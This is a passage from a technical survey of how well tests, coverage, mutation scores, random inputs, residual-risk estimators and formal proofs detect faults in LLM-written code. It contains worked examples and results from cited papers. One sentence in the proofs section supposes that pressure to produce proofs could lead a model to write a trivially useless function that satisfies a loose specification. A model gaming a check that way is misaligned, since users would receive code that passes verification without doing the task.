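| Selected by all three | 16.1 | 78.0% | 17 |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764 | 76.2% | 20 |

Sixteen tests therefore caught most of the wrong programs that 764 tests caught. The reduced sets include the original tests, so selecting by all three criteria added only six or seven tests per problem. The pattern was similar for ChatGPT, StarCoder and CodeGen-16B. Of their 34 wrong programs that had passed the original tests, the tests selected by coverage caught 7, those selected by mutants caught 11, and those selected by other models' wrong programs caught 30. Tests selected by all three criteria together also caught 30.

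Other models' mistakes were useful because models often make the same ones, but they also led to more tests. For the four models together, choosing tests using mutants added about 1.8 tests per problem and caught 20 wrong programs. Using known wrong programs added about 4 tests per problem and caught 46, which is about the same number per added test. The mutants may have done worse mainly because the algorithm stops once it has killed every mutant it can, which took only a few tests. Liu and colleagues did not report a comparison with the same number of randomly chosen tests, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

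The three GPT-4 programs that even the 16-test set missed show a risk of reducing a test suite. Each fails at least one of the 764 tests, but the algorithm dropped those tests because the ones it kept already covered the same branches, killed the same mutants and caught the other models' mistakes. The algorithm also ensures only that each known wrong program fails at least one test, so a new program with a slightly different version of the same fault may pass. A reduced set based on older models' mistakes could become less effective as models change.

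### Coverage and mutation score as predictors

Researchers studied whether coverage predicts fault detection long before language models wrote code. Larger test suites usually execute more code and find more faults, so coverage and fault detection can rise together even if coverage itself contributes little. Inozemtseva and Holmes found no strong correlation between coverage and effectiveness among suites of the same size, according to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026). Papadakis and colleagues found a similar result for mutation score and real bugs.

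*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) revisited both findings with more than 100,000 tests written by 11 models. Some models ran both with and without extended reasoning, which gave 13 configurations. The study used 318 methods from real Java projects, each with a buggy version and a fixed one. A suite detected the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

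When the models wrote tests for the fixed code, configurations with higher average branch coverage or mutation score detected more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 for each measure. With each suite limited to ten tests, the correlations were 0.86 for coverage and 0.83 for mutation score, so suite size did not explain them. But among samples of suites from a single model, the correlation between coverage and detection was typically below 0.2.

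Coverage was good at predicting which model wrote better tests, but not which of a model's own suites were better. The first result may arise because stronger models do better on both coverage and test quality. Comparing suites from the same model is closer to the problem of choosing tests, but it is also noisier, because each sample combined suites for 100 randomly chosen methods, and bugs are easier to find in some methods than in others.

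When the models wrote tests for the buggy code instead, coverage was a poor guide in both comparisons. In one case, a Java method was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal even if the program stored them in different types of object. The buggy version returned "false", and the model wrote a test that expected "false". Such a test executes the faulty line but still passes. Differential testing against a correct reference avoids this error.

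*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) directly examined faults in generated code. Five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 233,300 Python programs, and 73,785 of them behaved differently from the reference. The researchers discarded every fault that more than a quarter of the tests exposed. For each model and task, they kept only the remaining fault that was hardest to expose, which left 6,066.

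For each fault, Hamidi and colleagues drew tests at random from a pool written by a language model. They kept a test only if it raised the chosen measure, and stopped when the selected tests scored as high on that measure as the whole pool. After 100 repetitions per fault, the average share of faults exposed was 33% for statement coverage (the share of statements executed), 39% for branch coverage and 32% for mutation score. The paper's abstract describes mutation testing as marginally better than coverage, but it had the lowest of these averages. The ranking also varied between benchmarks, and the paper found little improvement over picking tests at random.

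These low figures partly reflect the choice of faults. If each test has a 10% chance of exposing a fault, four random tests together have a 34% chance. Half of the programs also came from prompts that the researchers had deliberately made ambiguous or incomplete. If a program is wrong because it omits an unstated rule, it has no branch for that rule, and small changes to its existing code are unlikely to reveal that the rule is missing.

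The tests' own assertions detected only 1% to 2% of the faults, because the model that wrote the tests had seen the faulty code and often took its behaviour as correct. Differential testing, with the reference as the oracle, would detect every fault the tests exposed, which was 32% to 39% of them. Low coverage is still a useful warning, since a test cannot expose a fault in code it never runs.

Detection rates on known wrong programs are more direct evidence, but programs that almost any test would catch can easily inflate them. About 16% of the 73,785 faulty programs failed more than 99% of the tests. Luo and colleagues compared collections of wrong contest submissions on 100 problems. Tests from one generator rejected nearly all of the wrong programs in the full collection, but only just over half of those left after the researchers removed trivial and repetitive ones.

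### The rank of the failure matrix

To decide which wrong programs to keep, Luo and colleagues arranged each problem's results in a matrix. Each row is a wrong program and each column a test, with a 1 if the program fails the test and a 0 if it passes. They give this example:

| | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| w2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| w3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| w4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

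The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Here t3 is the sum of t1 and t2, while t1, t2 and t4 are independent, so the rank is 3. Counting independent rows gives the same number.

If the rank is r, then r well-chosen tests are enough to reject every program that the full set rejects. The proof is short:

1. Choose r independent columns, b1 to br. Every column t of the matrix is then a weighted sum of them: t = c1·b1 + ... + cr·br.
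2. Suppose a program passes all r chosen tests. Its entry in each chosen column is 0.
3. Its entry in any other column t is then c1·0 + ... + cr·0 = 0, so it passes that test too.
4. A program that passes the r chosen tests therefore passes every test. Conversely, a program that fails any test in the full set must fail one of the chosen ones.

The rank is only an upper bound. In the example, t3 rejects w1, w2 and w3, and t4 rejects w4, so two tests are enough to reject all four programs. The greedy algorithm would choose t3 first, although Luo and colleagues describe it as adding no new diagnostic information. Its value depends on whether the tests only have to reject the programs or also have to tell them apart. Rejecting all four and also telling w1 from w2 takes three tests, since both programs fail t3 and pass t4.

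The bound is sometimes exact, as when each wrong program fails only one test and no two fail the same one, so every test is necessary. But the bound can also rise when the number of tests needed falls. The three tests for problem 58 in the earlier table have rank 3. Adding the test with [8, 8, 1, 2] and [8, 1], which rejects all four programs by itself, raises the rank to 4 but reduces the number of tests needed from two to one.

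In a real example, the contest problem "Sliding Window" asks for the smallest and largest number in each position of a window moving along a list. Luo and colleagues started with 96 wrong programs and kept 8, the rank of the matrix after filtering. The faults include arrays that are too small and a program that reads the answer before it has added the newest number. In the published results for these eight programs on ten tests, tests 1, 7, 8 and 9 together reject all eight. No three tests could do this, because one program fails only test 7, another only test 8, another only tests 4 and 9, and another only tests 1 and 2.

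Those four tests would not necessarily reject the other 88 programs, because the proof covers choosing tests and does not extend to choosing programs in a similar way. Suppose one program fails tests 1 and 2, a second fails tests 3 and 4, a third fails tests 1 and 3, and a fourth fails tests 2 and 4. The rank is 3, and any three of the programs are independent. Tests 1 and 3 together reject the first three programs but accept the fourth. A suite that rejects every program in TC-Bench could therefore accept some that Luo and colleagues left out, as well as new ones with different faults.

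For each problem, TC-Bench keeps a number of wrong programs equal to the rank, on average 10.7. Most ranks in the 100-problem comparison are below 20, and a few are close to 30. These figures exclude the simplest problems, because Luo and colleagues dropped every problem with a rank below 5 and every problem for which a single test rejected all the wrong programs. They also removed programs that failed more than 80% of the tests.

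The bound applies to the best choice from an existing set of tests, and newly generated tests may do much worse. With about as many tests as the rank, even the best generation methods missed more than a third of the wrong programs. Luo and colleagues also tried larger numbers of tests, up to five times the rank. The first doubling helped most, and results mostly levelled off between three and five times the rank. The order of the generation methods hardly changed, so a weak method with five times as many tests generally still did worse than a strong one. Later tests from the same generator probably rechecked behaviour that earlier ones had covered.

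### The information gain of a test

Choosing tests by set cover is safe only if the tests are valid, because the greedy algorithm favours an invalid test that rejects every program, even correct ones. When a model writes both the inputs and the expected outputs, the selection measure must also account for correct programs.

Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They run 16 sampled programs on each generated test. Let E be a program's result on that test (pass or fail) and Y its grade, the share of the benchmark's own tests that it passes. The information gain is

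I(E; Y) = Σ P(e, y) · ln( P(e, y) / (P(e) · P(y)) )

where the sum runs over every combination of result and grade, and the probabilities are shares of the 16 programs. A test that fails good programs and passes bad ones would also score highly on this formula. Nunez and Najafirad therefore set the value to zero unless passing the test goes with a higher grade.

In one task, the program has to count the sequences of N positive whole numbers whose product is M. Eight of the 16 programs were correct:

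| Test | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 3, M = 12, answer 18 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0.685 |
| N = 1, M = 1, answer 1 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 |

Both tests are valid, but the second gives no information because every program passes it. The value for the first depends on using grades. If Y recorded only whether a program was correct, the gain would be 0.497, because one wrong program passed. The reported 0.685 is the highest possible score for a test with nine passes and seven failures. A test reaches that score only if the grade determines the result exactly, so the wrong program that passed must have had a different grade from all seven that failed.

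With only 16 programs, this can make a test look better than it is. If all 16 had different grades, you could tell from a program's grade whether it passed any given test. Every test with nine passes would then score 0.685, as long as the programs that passed had even a slightly higher average grade than those that failed. The problem remains even though the grades take only a limited number of values, which Nunez and Najafirad say makes a correction for small samples unnecessary.

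Information gain rates each test separately, so two copies of a good test would both score well. The method therefore first removes any test that has the same pattern of results as one it keeps. In a task about Fibonacci-like sequences, one test checked the third term and another checked the fourth, but both rejected the same two of the 16 programs, so only one was worth keeping. The method reduces 32 generated tests per task to 16.

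Nunez and Najafirad use the measure as a reward when they train a model to write both programs and tests. When they used a simpler reward based on how many programs passed, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 33.9% on five benchmarks instead of 35.9%.

On new problems, 86.8% of the programs that passed all 16 of the trained model's tests were correct according to the benchmark's tests, compared with 53.7% of those that passed 12 to 15. A correct program passes every valid test, so many of the generated tests were still wrong, and rejecting programs for a single failure would have discarded many correct ones.

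One of the false accepts came from a task with two arrays, A and B, and operations that update an element, find the smallest value in a range, or copy one array to the other. Instead of copying the contents, the faulty program made both names refer to the same array, so later changes to one also changed the other. It passed all 16 selected tests, even though they had 16 different inputs and 16 different patterns of results. To expose the fault, a test has to copy an array, update one of the two and then query the other. The generated tests used short lists of operations and never combined these three steps. The program failed four of the benchmark's eight tests.

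## How many random inputs a verdict needs

To choose a small set of tests, a tester needs some idea of what could go wrong, either from earlier wrong programs or from inserted faults. A tester can use random inputs without knowing this, but has to run more of them. The number needed depends on p, the probability that the wrong program fails on a random input.

### One wrong program

If the generator draws each input independently, a wrong program passes one input with probability 1 − p and passes n inputs with probability

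(1 − p)^n

To catch the program 95% of the time, the tester has to bring this down to 0.05, which takes n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) inputs. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so

n ≈ 3 / p

| Failure probability p | Chance of passing 100 inputs | Chance of passing 1,000 inputs | Inputs for 95% detection | Inputs for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003% | practically zero | 29 | 44 |
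| 0.01 | 37% | 0.004% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Detecting a fault that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many random inputs, but raising the chance of detection from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

ChatGPT's function for problem 58 fails on 26% of the pairs of numbers from 0 to 15, so ten random inputs expose the error about 95% of the time.

For the MBPP function that returns "true" only for the Woodall number 383, p is 0.006 on the numbers from 1 to 1,000, so a 95% chance of detecting the error takes about 500 random inputs. Testing all 1,000 numbers takes only twice as long and is certain to detect it. Random sampling makes sense only when there are too many possible inputs to test them all.

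The formula also requires independent inputs from a generator that doesn't change. EvalPlus's mutation loop breaks both conditions because it builds new inputs from earlier ones, so a thousand of its inputs may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones.

### Reading a clean run backwards

If a candidate agrees with the reference on 1,000 independent inputs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below about 0.003, because a program with a failure probability of 0.003 would agree on all 1,000 only 5% of the time. In general, the limit after n inputs with no disagreement is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

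Passing 1,000 random inputs does not mean a program has a 95% chance of being correct. If a model writes 100 wrong programs that each fail on 0.3% of random inputs, about five will pass all 1,000. An evaluator who keeps only the programs that pass will keep those five and can't distinguish them from correct ones by their test results.

The limit also applies only to the generator that produced the inputs. ChatGPT's function for problem 58 would pass a million inputs with values from 0 to 7, which puts p below 0.000003 for that generator, but the same function fails on a quarter of inputs with values up to 15.

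### Many wrong programs

A benchmark has to reject many wrong programs, and their failure probabilities differ. The expected detection rate after n inputs is

1 − E[(1 − p)^n]

where E is the average over the wrong programs. Take an invented mix in which half the wrong programs have p = 0.1, 30% have p = 0.001, and 20% have p = 0 because the generator never produces the inputs they fail on.

| Inputs | Wrong programs detected | Share of the undetected programs with p = 0 |
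|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 30% |
| 100 | 53% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 69% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 80% | practically 100% |

The first hundred inputs catch nearly all the programs with p = 0.1. After that, additional inputs mainly catch programs with p = 0.001, and the share caught levels off at 80% because the generator cannot expose the rest. Beyond 10,000 inputs, the tester can catch almost no more programs without changing the generator.

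Using the average failure probability would overestimate how many wrong programs random inputs catch. The mean p in this mix is 0.05. If every wrong program had that value, 100 inputs would catch 99.4% of them instead of 53%.

The number of inputs needed grows slowly with the number of wrong programs. Suppose a problem has 37 wrong programs, and each fails on a random input with probability p = 0.01. The chance that at least one passes all n inputs is at most 37 × 0.99^n, however much their failures overlap, so about 660 inputs are enough to catch all of them 95% of the time. A single such program would take about 300. The few programs with a very small p make complete detection difficult.

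### TCGBench and its saturation formula

In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how well tests detect faulty solutions on TCGBench, their collection of 1,840 recent problems from the contest sites AtCoder, Codeforces and Nowcoder. Each problem has an average of 37 human submissions that gave a wrong answer or ran out of time. The baseline method takes random inputs from a language model and expected outputs from a correct solution.

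On the AtCoder problems, 100 random tests caught 82.9% of the wrong submissions, but they caught every wrong submission on only 21.9% of the problems. If each of 37 submissions had an independent 82.9% chance of detection, the tests would catch all 37 on about 0.1% of problems, far below 21.9%. The misses must therefore be concentrated on certain problems. Some problems have only faults that are easy to detect, while on others many submissions probably share a fault that random inputs rarely trigger.

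Ma and colleagues observed that detection levels off as tests accumulate, and they explain this by correlation between tests. Their approximate upper limit is

detection rate ≈ 1 − (1 − p̄)^( n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

where p̄ is the average chance that one test exposes an error and ρ is the average correlation between the tests' results. The exponent is an "effective" number of tests, an idea from survey sampling, where ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten strangers. As n grows, the exponent approaches 1/ρ, so the formula implies a ceiling of 1 − (1 − p̄)^(1/ρ), which is always below 100%.

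This ceiling does not exist when a single fixed program is tested on independent inputs. Whether the program fails on one input has no bearing on whether it fails on the next, so ρ is zero and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^n, which approaches 100% as n grows unless p is zero.

Correlation appears when different programs go into one average. In the invented mix, a program that fails the first input almost certainly has p = 0.1, which makes it more likely than average to fail the second. The correlation equals the variance of p divided by p̄(1 − p̄), about 0.052 here. Putting this into the formula gives:

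| Inputs | True detection rate | Saturation formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 30% |
| 100 | 53% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 69% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 63% |

The true rate exceeds the supposed upper limit at three of the four sizes. The formula is even less accurate if we remove the undetectable programs from the mix and keep the other two kinds in the same proportions. It then gives a ceiling of 81%, although enough inputs would catch every program.

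The error comes from a shortcut Ma and colleagues take in deriving the chance of no failures. They find the number of independent tests that would give the same variance in the count of failed tests, then calculate the chance from that number. But a mean and a variance do not determine this chance. It depends on how many programs have a p at or near zero, which can differ greatly between two mixes of programs with the same variance.

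Tests of a single program can also be correlated if they all come from one generator that a model wrote badly. The same reasoning applies, except that we average over generators as well as programs. More inputs keep raising the detection rate toward a limit, which is the share of program-generator pairs with p above zero.

The measurements fit either explanation. On a subset of 270 newer problems, random tests caught 77.8% of wrong submissions with 20 tests and 81.1% with 50, so improvement had slowed but not stopped. If every 2.5-fold increase in the number of tests kept removing the same share of the remaining misses, halving them would take about 2,800 tests. Results from only a few hundred tests would therefore look like a plateau even if detection were still improving.

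Adding a second generator can help more than drawing more inputs from the first. Ma and colleagues mixed random tests from two language models on the Codeforces problems. Averaged over suite sizes up to 50, tests from DeepSeek-V3 caught every wrong submission on 20% of problems, tests from Qwen2.5-72B did so on 17%, and mixed suites did so on 26%. A program with p = 0 for one generator may well have a positive p for the other. The paper's main proposal is SAGA, a generator that uses human solutions to choose inputs.

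### Good-Turing estimation of the remaining risk

The rule of three uses only the fact that no input failed. A fuzzer also records what each input did, which can help estimate how much behaviour the inputs have not yet triggered. The standard method is the Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented while working on the Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

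Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought the method to fuzzing from ecology, where biologists use it to estimate how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a new species. In fuzzing, an input plays the part of the animal, and each branch it executes can count as a species. Let f1 be the number of branches that exactly one of the n inputs has reached. The estimate for new discoveries is

U = f1 / n

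If an input reaches a branch with probability q, the probability that exactly one of n inputs reaches it is n·q·(1 − q)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives q·(1 − q)^(n−1), the probability that the first n − 1 inputs miss the branch and the nth reaches it. Summing over all branches gives the expected number of new branches that the nth input reaches. Many branches seen only once therefore suggest that many others remain unseen.

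Suppose 1,000 inputs leave two branches that only one input reached. The estimate is 2/1,000, or 0.002. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, also gives a formula for the estimate after m further inputs:

U(n + m) = (f1 / n) · ( n·f0 / (n·f0 + f1) )^(m+1)

Here f0, the estimated number of branches still unseen, is f1² / (2·f2), where f2 is the number of branches that exactly two inputs reached. If f2 is 1 in this example, f0 is 2, and another 1,000 inputs would lower the estimate to about 0.0007. A tester can use this projection to decide whether more inputs are worth running.

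Böhme extends the argument from new branches to errors by treating an error as a species of its own. The chance of finding a new error can't exceed the chance of finding a new species of any kind. If no error has appeared, the Good-Turing estimate should therefore be an upper limit on the residual risk, the probability that the next input exposes one.

This estimate works well for errors in code that the fuzzer has not yet reached, but not for wrong outputs from code it has already covered. ChatGPT's function for problem 58 has no branches, so after two inputs every line has run twice, and f1 and the estimate are both zero. The true failure probability with numbers from 0 to 15 is 26%. There is a 55% chance that both inputs pass, which leaves the tester with no warning of the error.

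A tester could instead count every distinct output as a species. The 120 possible pairs give 120 different outputs, so after ten inputs nearly all the outputs seen would have occurred only once, and the estimate would average about 0.93, which is a valid upper limit but too high to be useful. The method needs species few enough that testing stops finding new ones, but fine enough to separate right outputs from wrong ones. A short function may have no such species.

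Even for new branches, the estimate can be much too high, because branches are not independent. One input that enters a new part of the program may reach a thousand new branches at once. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the hundredth input does this and raises f1 from 4 to 1,021. The estimate becomes 10.21, though a probability cannot exceed 1.

Their solution is to count the inputs that reached at least one such branch, not the branches themselves. In the example, that gives 3/100. They also tested it on real software. After 24 hours of fuzzing the font library Freetype2, 425 parts of the code had run exactly once, but only 59 inputs had reached them. When the fuzzer then ran the same number of new inputs, 58 of those reached code that the first 24 hours had missed. Across eight programs, the new estimator's median error was a fifth of the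 old one's.

### Coverage guidance changes the odds

Both versions of the estimator assume that the inputs come from a fixed distribution. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption by design, because it generates new inputs based on what code the earlier ones reached.

In the earlier example of code that runs only after four particular bytes, the next input has no chance of reaching that code until the fuzzer has found three of the bytes, and a 1 in 1,024 chance from then on. A long clean run before that point is no evidence about what happens after it. The same objection applies to the rule of three, because p changes during the run.

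Böhme at first found that the estimators performed reasonably well despite this, in a total of 8.2 months of running the fuzzer AFL on six programs. But Böhme and Liyanage (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, concluded that estimators designed for a fixed distribution substantially underestimate the risk of coverage-guided fuzzing. An engineer who relies on them might have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

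Lee and Böhme describe two corrections. The simpler one counts only what has happened since the fuzzer last kept an input, because the distribution does not change until it keeps another. The other makes a separate estimate for each kept input and weights it by how often the fuzzer selects that input to modify. The weighted version is more accurate, and counting inputs instead of branches improves it further.

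DIFUZZI is coverage-guided, so its inputs are not independent, and 1,000 clean ones do not show that p is below 0.003. They may well be better at finding faults than 1,000 independent inputs. A tester who also wants an upper limit on p can follow the guided run with a separate batch of independent inputs from the same generator.

### More tests for choosing among samples

The calculations so far assume an oracle that is always right. Often there is no reference solution, and a model writes both the test inputs and the expected outputs. More tests can still help in that case, but for a different reason.

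In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model write up to 200 candidate programs for each HumanEval+ problem. CodeRM-8B, a small model they had trained to write unit tests, wrote up to 100 for each problem, each containing one or more test cases. They selected the candidate that passed the most unit tests and checked it against the benchmark's own tests.

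| Model that wrote the programs | Correct with a random choice | Correct with the choice by CodeRM-8B's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 53.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.8% | 78.0% |
| Llama3-70B | 73.7% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.0% | 86.4% |

The weakest model gained the most, and all four models are old, so current models would probably gain less on these problems. Extra tests also helped more on hard problems than on easy ones. On LiveCodeBench, however, selection raised Llama3-8B's score only from 12.0% to 15.2%. Selection cannot help when no candidate is correct, and tests for harder problems are harder to write.

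Using more unit tests reduced false rejects but increased false accepts. A single test from CodeRM-8B wrongly accepted 11.2% of incorrect programs and wrongly rejected 38.6% of correct ones. With 100 tests and a vote, false accepts rose to 16.5% and false rejects fell to 22.7%.

Extra tests can never increase false accepts when a candidate must pass every test, but they can when the tests vote. Requiring a pass on every test is unworkable with tests this unreliable. If their errors were independent, a correct program would pass ten out of ten less than 1% of the time. Voting lets a correct program fail some bad tests, but it also lets some wrong programs through.

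Voting works best when the tests make different mistakes. When Zeyao Ma and colleagues used one test per problem, tests from Gemma-2-27B were much worse than those from Llama3.1-70B, but with 100 per problem they were about as good. The researchers suspect Gemma's tests were more varied.

With one combination of models, accuracy fell as the number of candidate programs grew, probably because a larger sample is more likely to include a wrong program that passes the faulty tests.

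### The case for proofs

However many inputs a tester runs, some faults are rare enough to be missed. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 passes 1,000 random tests 90% of the time. For this reason, *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that benchmarks include tasks with a formal specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do, and require a proof that the program meets it. A proof checker such as Lean can verify the proof automatically, and a verified proof covers every input.

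The example of one fault in 10,000 inputs is weaker than it looks, because by the 3/p rule 30,000 inputs would catch the fault 95% of the time, and a function that takes a millisecond can run on them in half a minute. The argument is much stronger for faults that a generator almost never reaches. Amrollahi and colleagues cite the binary search in Java's standard library, which for nearly a decade calculated the middle position by adding two positions and halving the sum. In an array of more than about a billion elements, the sum could become too large for its variable, so generators that make small arrays would never have found the fault.

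They also appeal to undecidability. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it eventually stops, and no set of tests can show that a program stops on every input. A proof can show this for a particular program, because someone supplies the argument and the checker only has to verify it. But a correct program may go without a verdict if nobody finds a proof.

In their experiment, that happened most of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 wrote programs for two sets of Lean tasks, Verina and VeriBench. For each program that passed the tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, up to 50 more to prove it incorrect.

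| Outcome | Opus 4.6, Verina | GPT-5.1, Verina | Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |
| Failed the tests | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Passed, and the model proved it correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Passed, and the model proved it wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed, but the model found neither proof | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |

Of the 382 programs that passed the tests, the models proved 66 correct and none wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the other 316 are probably correct too, so the experiment measures how often these models could produce a proof, not how often the tests were mistaken. Accepting only proven programs would have meant rejecting most of the correct ones. Both models now have stronger successors, so the share without a proof is probably smaller today.

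Six real bugs in three Python libraries provide more direct evidence against the tests. Each time, the faulty code passed the project's own tests, but a short specification, typically 28 lines of Lean, distinguished it from the corrected version. The researchers chose these six for clarity from about twenty attempts, so they do not show how often such specifications would work.

One of the bugs was in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A function was supposed to return the derangements of a list, meaning the rearrangements that leave no element in its original place. It compared each rearrangement with the sorted list instead of the original. Given [1, 0], it therefore returned [1, 0], which leaves both elements in place.

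The specification states that every rearrangement the function accepts must differ from the original list in every position. A tester could find this bug without a proof by checking that property on random inputs. For three different numbers in random order, the faulty function violates it whenever the list is not already sorted, which is five times out of six. The project's tests did not check this property on an unsorted input.

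The main objection to relying on proofs is that specifications can be wrong too, and this one shows how. A function that rejects every rearrangement satisfies the specification, which doesn't require it to accept any. Amrollahi and colleagues left that requirement out deliberately, only to isolate the bug, but a benchmark author could omit it by accident. Pressure to produce proofs could then lead a model to write the useless function.

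They answer that a specification is easier to review than a test suite, because it is a single explicit statement that experts can check once and reuse for every LLM. Task writers would also have to settle questions that many descriptions leave open, such as whether MBPP's "maximum value" includes decimals. But reviewers would also have to check the Lean model of Python, because a Lean proof about a Python program is a proof about that model, which may be wrong. If the model always listed a set's elements in ascending order, a prover could show that ChatGPT's function for problem 58 is correct for every input, even though the real function returns [8, 1, 6].

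## Contest problems, where random inputs fall short

The overflow in Java's binary search went unnoticed for years because it occurred only with arrays of more than a billion elements. Contest problems lead to many faults that, like this one, appear only on particular inputs. A typical problem allows inputs with hundreds of thousands of elements, sets a time limit of a few seconds, and has a tempting solution that works on most inputs. Random inputs seldom have the size and structure that make that solution fail.

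### Faults that depend on size and shape

Suppose a task gives a tree of up to 100,000 nodes, in which every node except the root hangs from a parent, and asks how many nodes the branch below each node contains. A short Python solution calls itself on every child:

```python
def size(v):
    total = 1
    for child in children[v]:
        total += size(child)
    return total

parent = [random.randrange(v) for v in range(1, n)]   # random tree
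parent = [v - 1 for v in range(1, n)]                 # chain
```

By default, Python stops a program when its function calls are nested about 1,000 deep, so this program crashes on a deep tree. The first generator line attaches each new node to a random earlier one. With 100,000 nodes, the tree is typically only about 30 levels deep.

The failure probability p is practically zero. Node v is attached to any particular earlier node with probability 1/v. For some node to be d levels down, there must be a sequence of d nodes, each attached to the one before it. Adding up the probabilities of all such sequences gives at most H^d / d!, where H = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/99,999, or about 12.1. For a depth of 100, this is less than 1 in 10^49. The second generator line produces a chain, which crashes the program every time.

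Overflow is often easier to reach. Suppose a C++ program multiplies two side lengths of up to 50,000 and stores the area in a 32-bit variable, which holds values up to 2,147,483,647. About 1% of random pairs have a product above that limit, so a hundred random pairs miss the fault 35% of the time. A single test with both sides at 50,000 always exposes it.

Exposing a slow program takes an input that is both large and of a kind the program handles slowly. A simple version of quicksort, which splits a list around its first element, makes about 4 million comparisons for 200,000 numbers in random order. If the numbers are already sorted, it makes 20 billion and exceeds the time limit. A sorted list of 1,000 numbers takes only 500,000 comparisons, so a small test would not expose the problem.

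### Passing LiveCodeBench, failing LeetCode

Many of LiveCodeBench's problems come from LeetCode, which does not publish its tests, so LiveCodeBench relies largely on inputs from generators written by a language model and gets the expected outputs from a correct solution. Ma and colleagues, who built TCGBench, submitted model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests to LeetCode's own judge. It found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

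Models write fewer correct programs for hard problems, so wrong programs would make up a larger share of those accepted even if the tests were equally strict. The tests for hard problems are therefore not necessarily twice as weak. LeetCode also rejects slow programs, so some of these solutions may give the right answers but run too slowly.

Ma and colleagues also measured how often the tests caught wrong human submissions to 101 AtCoder problems. With 40 tests per problem, LiveCodeBench's suites caught 79% of the wrong submissions, but they caught all of them on only 20% of the problems. The detection rate is probably higher for model-written programs, because the researchers found that models' mistakes were more alike than people's and that generated tests missed human mistakes more often.

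Submitting every program to the official judge would make generated tests unnecessary, but it is seldom practical. *AetherCode* points out that Codeforces prohibits crawlers on its judging interface and limits how often users can submit. AtCoder stopped publishing its official tests for new contests in December 2024.

### Generator, validator and checker

*CodeContests+*, the collection that Wang and colleagues built, replaces the mutated tests in CodeContests with tests from small programs that a language model writes for each problem:

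1. One agent lists the task's constraints and the mistakes that contestants are likely to make. It then writes a generator with adjustable settings and about 20 commands for running it.
2. Another agent writes a validator and tries it on the sample inputs in the task description. If the validator rejects a sample, the agent revises it.
3. The validator checks every generated input. When one breaks a rule, the generator's author receives the reason and revises the program.
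4. A correct solution computes the expected outputs.
5. A further agent writes a checker, which matters most for tasks with several right answers.

For the tree problem, one command could request a chain of 100,000 nodes, which a model could not reliably write out directly. The sample inputs can reveal a validator that is too strict, but not one that overlooks a rule. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to catch such omissions. Even expert setters make them. One problem at the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, the main contest for university teams, had an invalid test.

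Wang and colleagues compared the old and new tests on the same 10,166 problems, with up to 100 correct and 100 wrong submissions for each. The old tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions on more than 4,000 problems, because of invalid inputs and missing checkers. With about 98 new tests per problem, nearly twice as many problems as with the old tests had suites that accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. Even 25 new tests per problem raised that number by more than 80%.

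AutoCode, the system by Zhou and colleagues, chooses its checker the same way it chooses its validator, by keeping whichever of three versions gets the most of 40 prepared cases right. Each case has an input, a plausible output, the correct output and the verdict the checker should reach.

AutoCode also handles interactive problems, in which the candidate exchanges messages with the judge. In a guessing game, for example, the candidate proposes numbers and the judge answers "higher" or "lower". The model writes three versions of the judge and several slightly faulty copies of the reference solution. AutoCode gives priority to versions that accept the reference and, among those, to the one that rejects the most faulty copies.

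On 7,538 older problems, AutoCode's tests accepted 85.9% of correct human submissions and rejected 96.3% of wrong ones. On 720 recent Codeforces problems, including interactive ones, they accepted 98.8% of correct programs and rejected 98.7% of wrong ones. For the recent problems, GPT-5 wrote the tests instead of o3, and language models wrote the programs instead of people. Either change could have raised the rates; the problems themselves were not easier to test. Only a quarter of the language models' programs were correct, so about 4% of the accepted ones were wrong.

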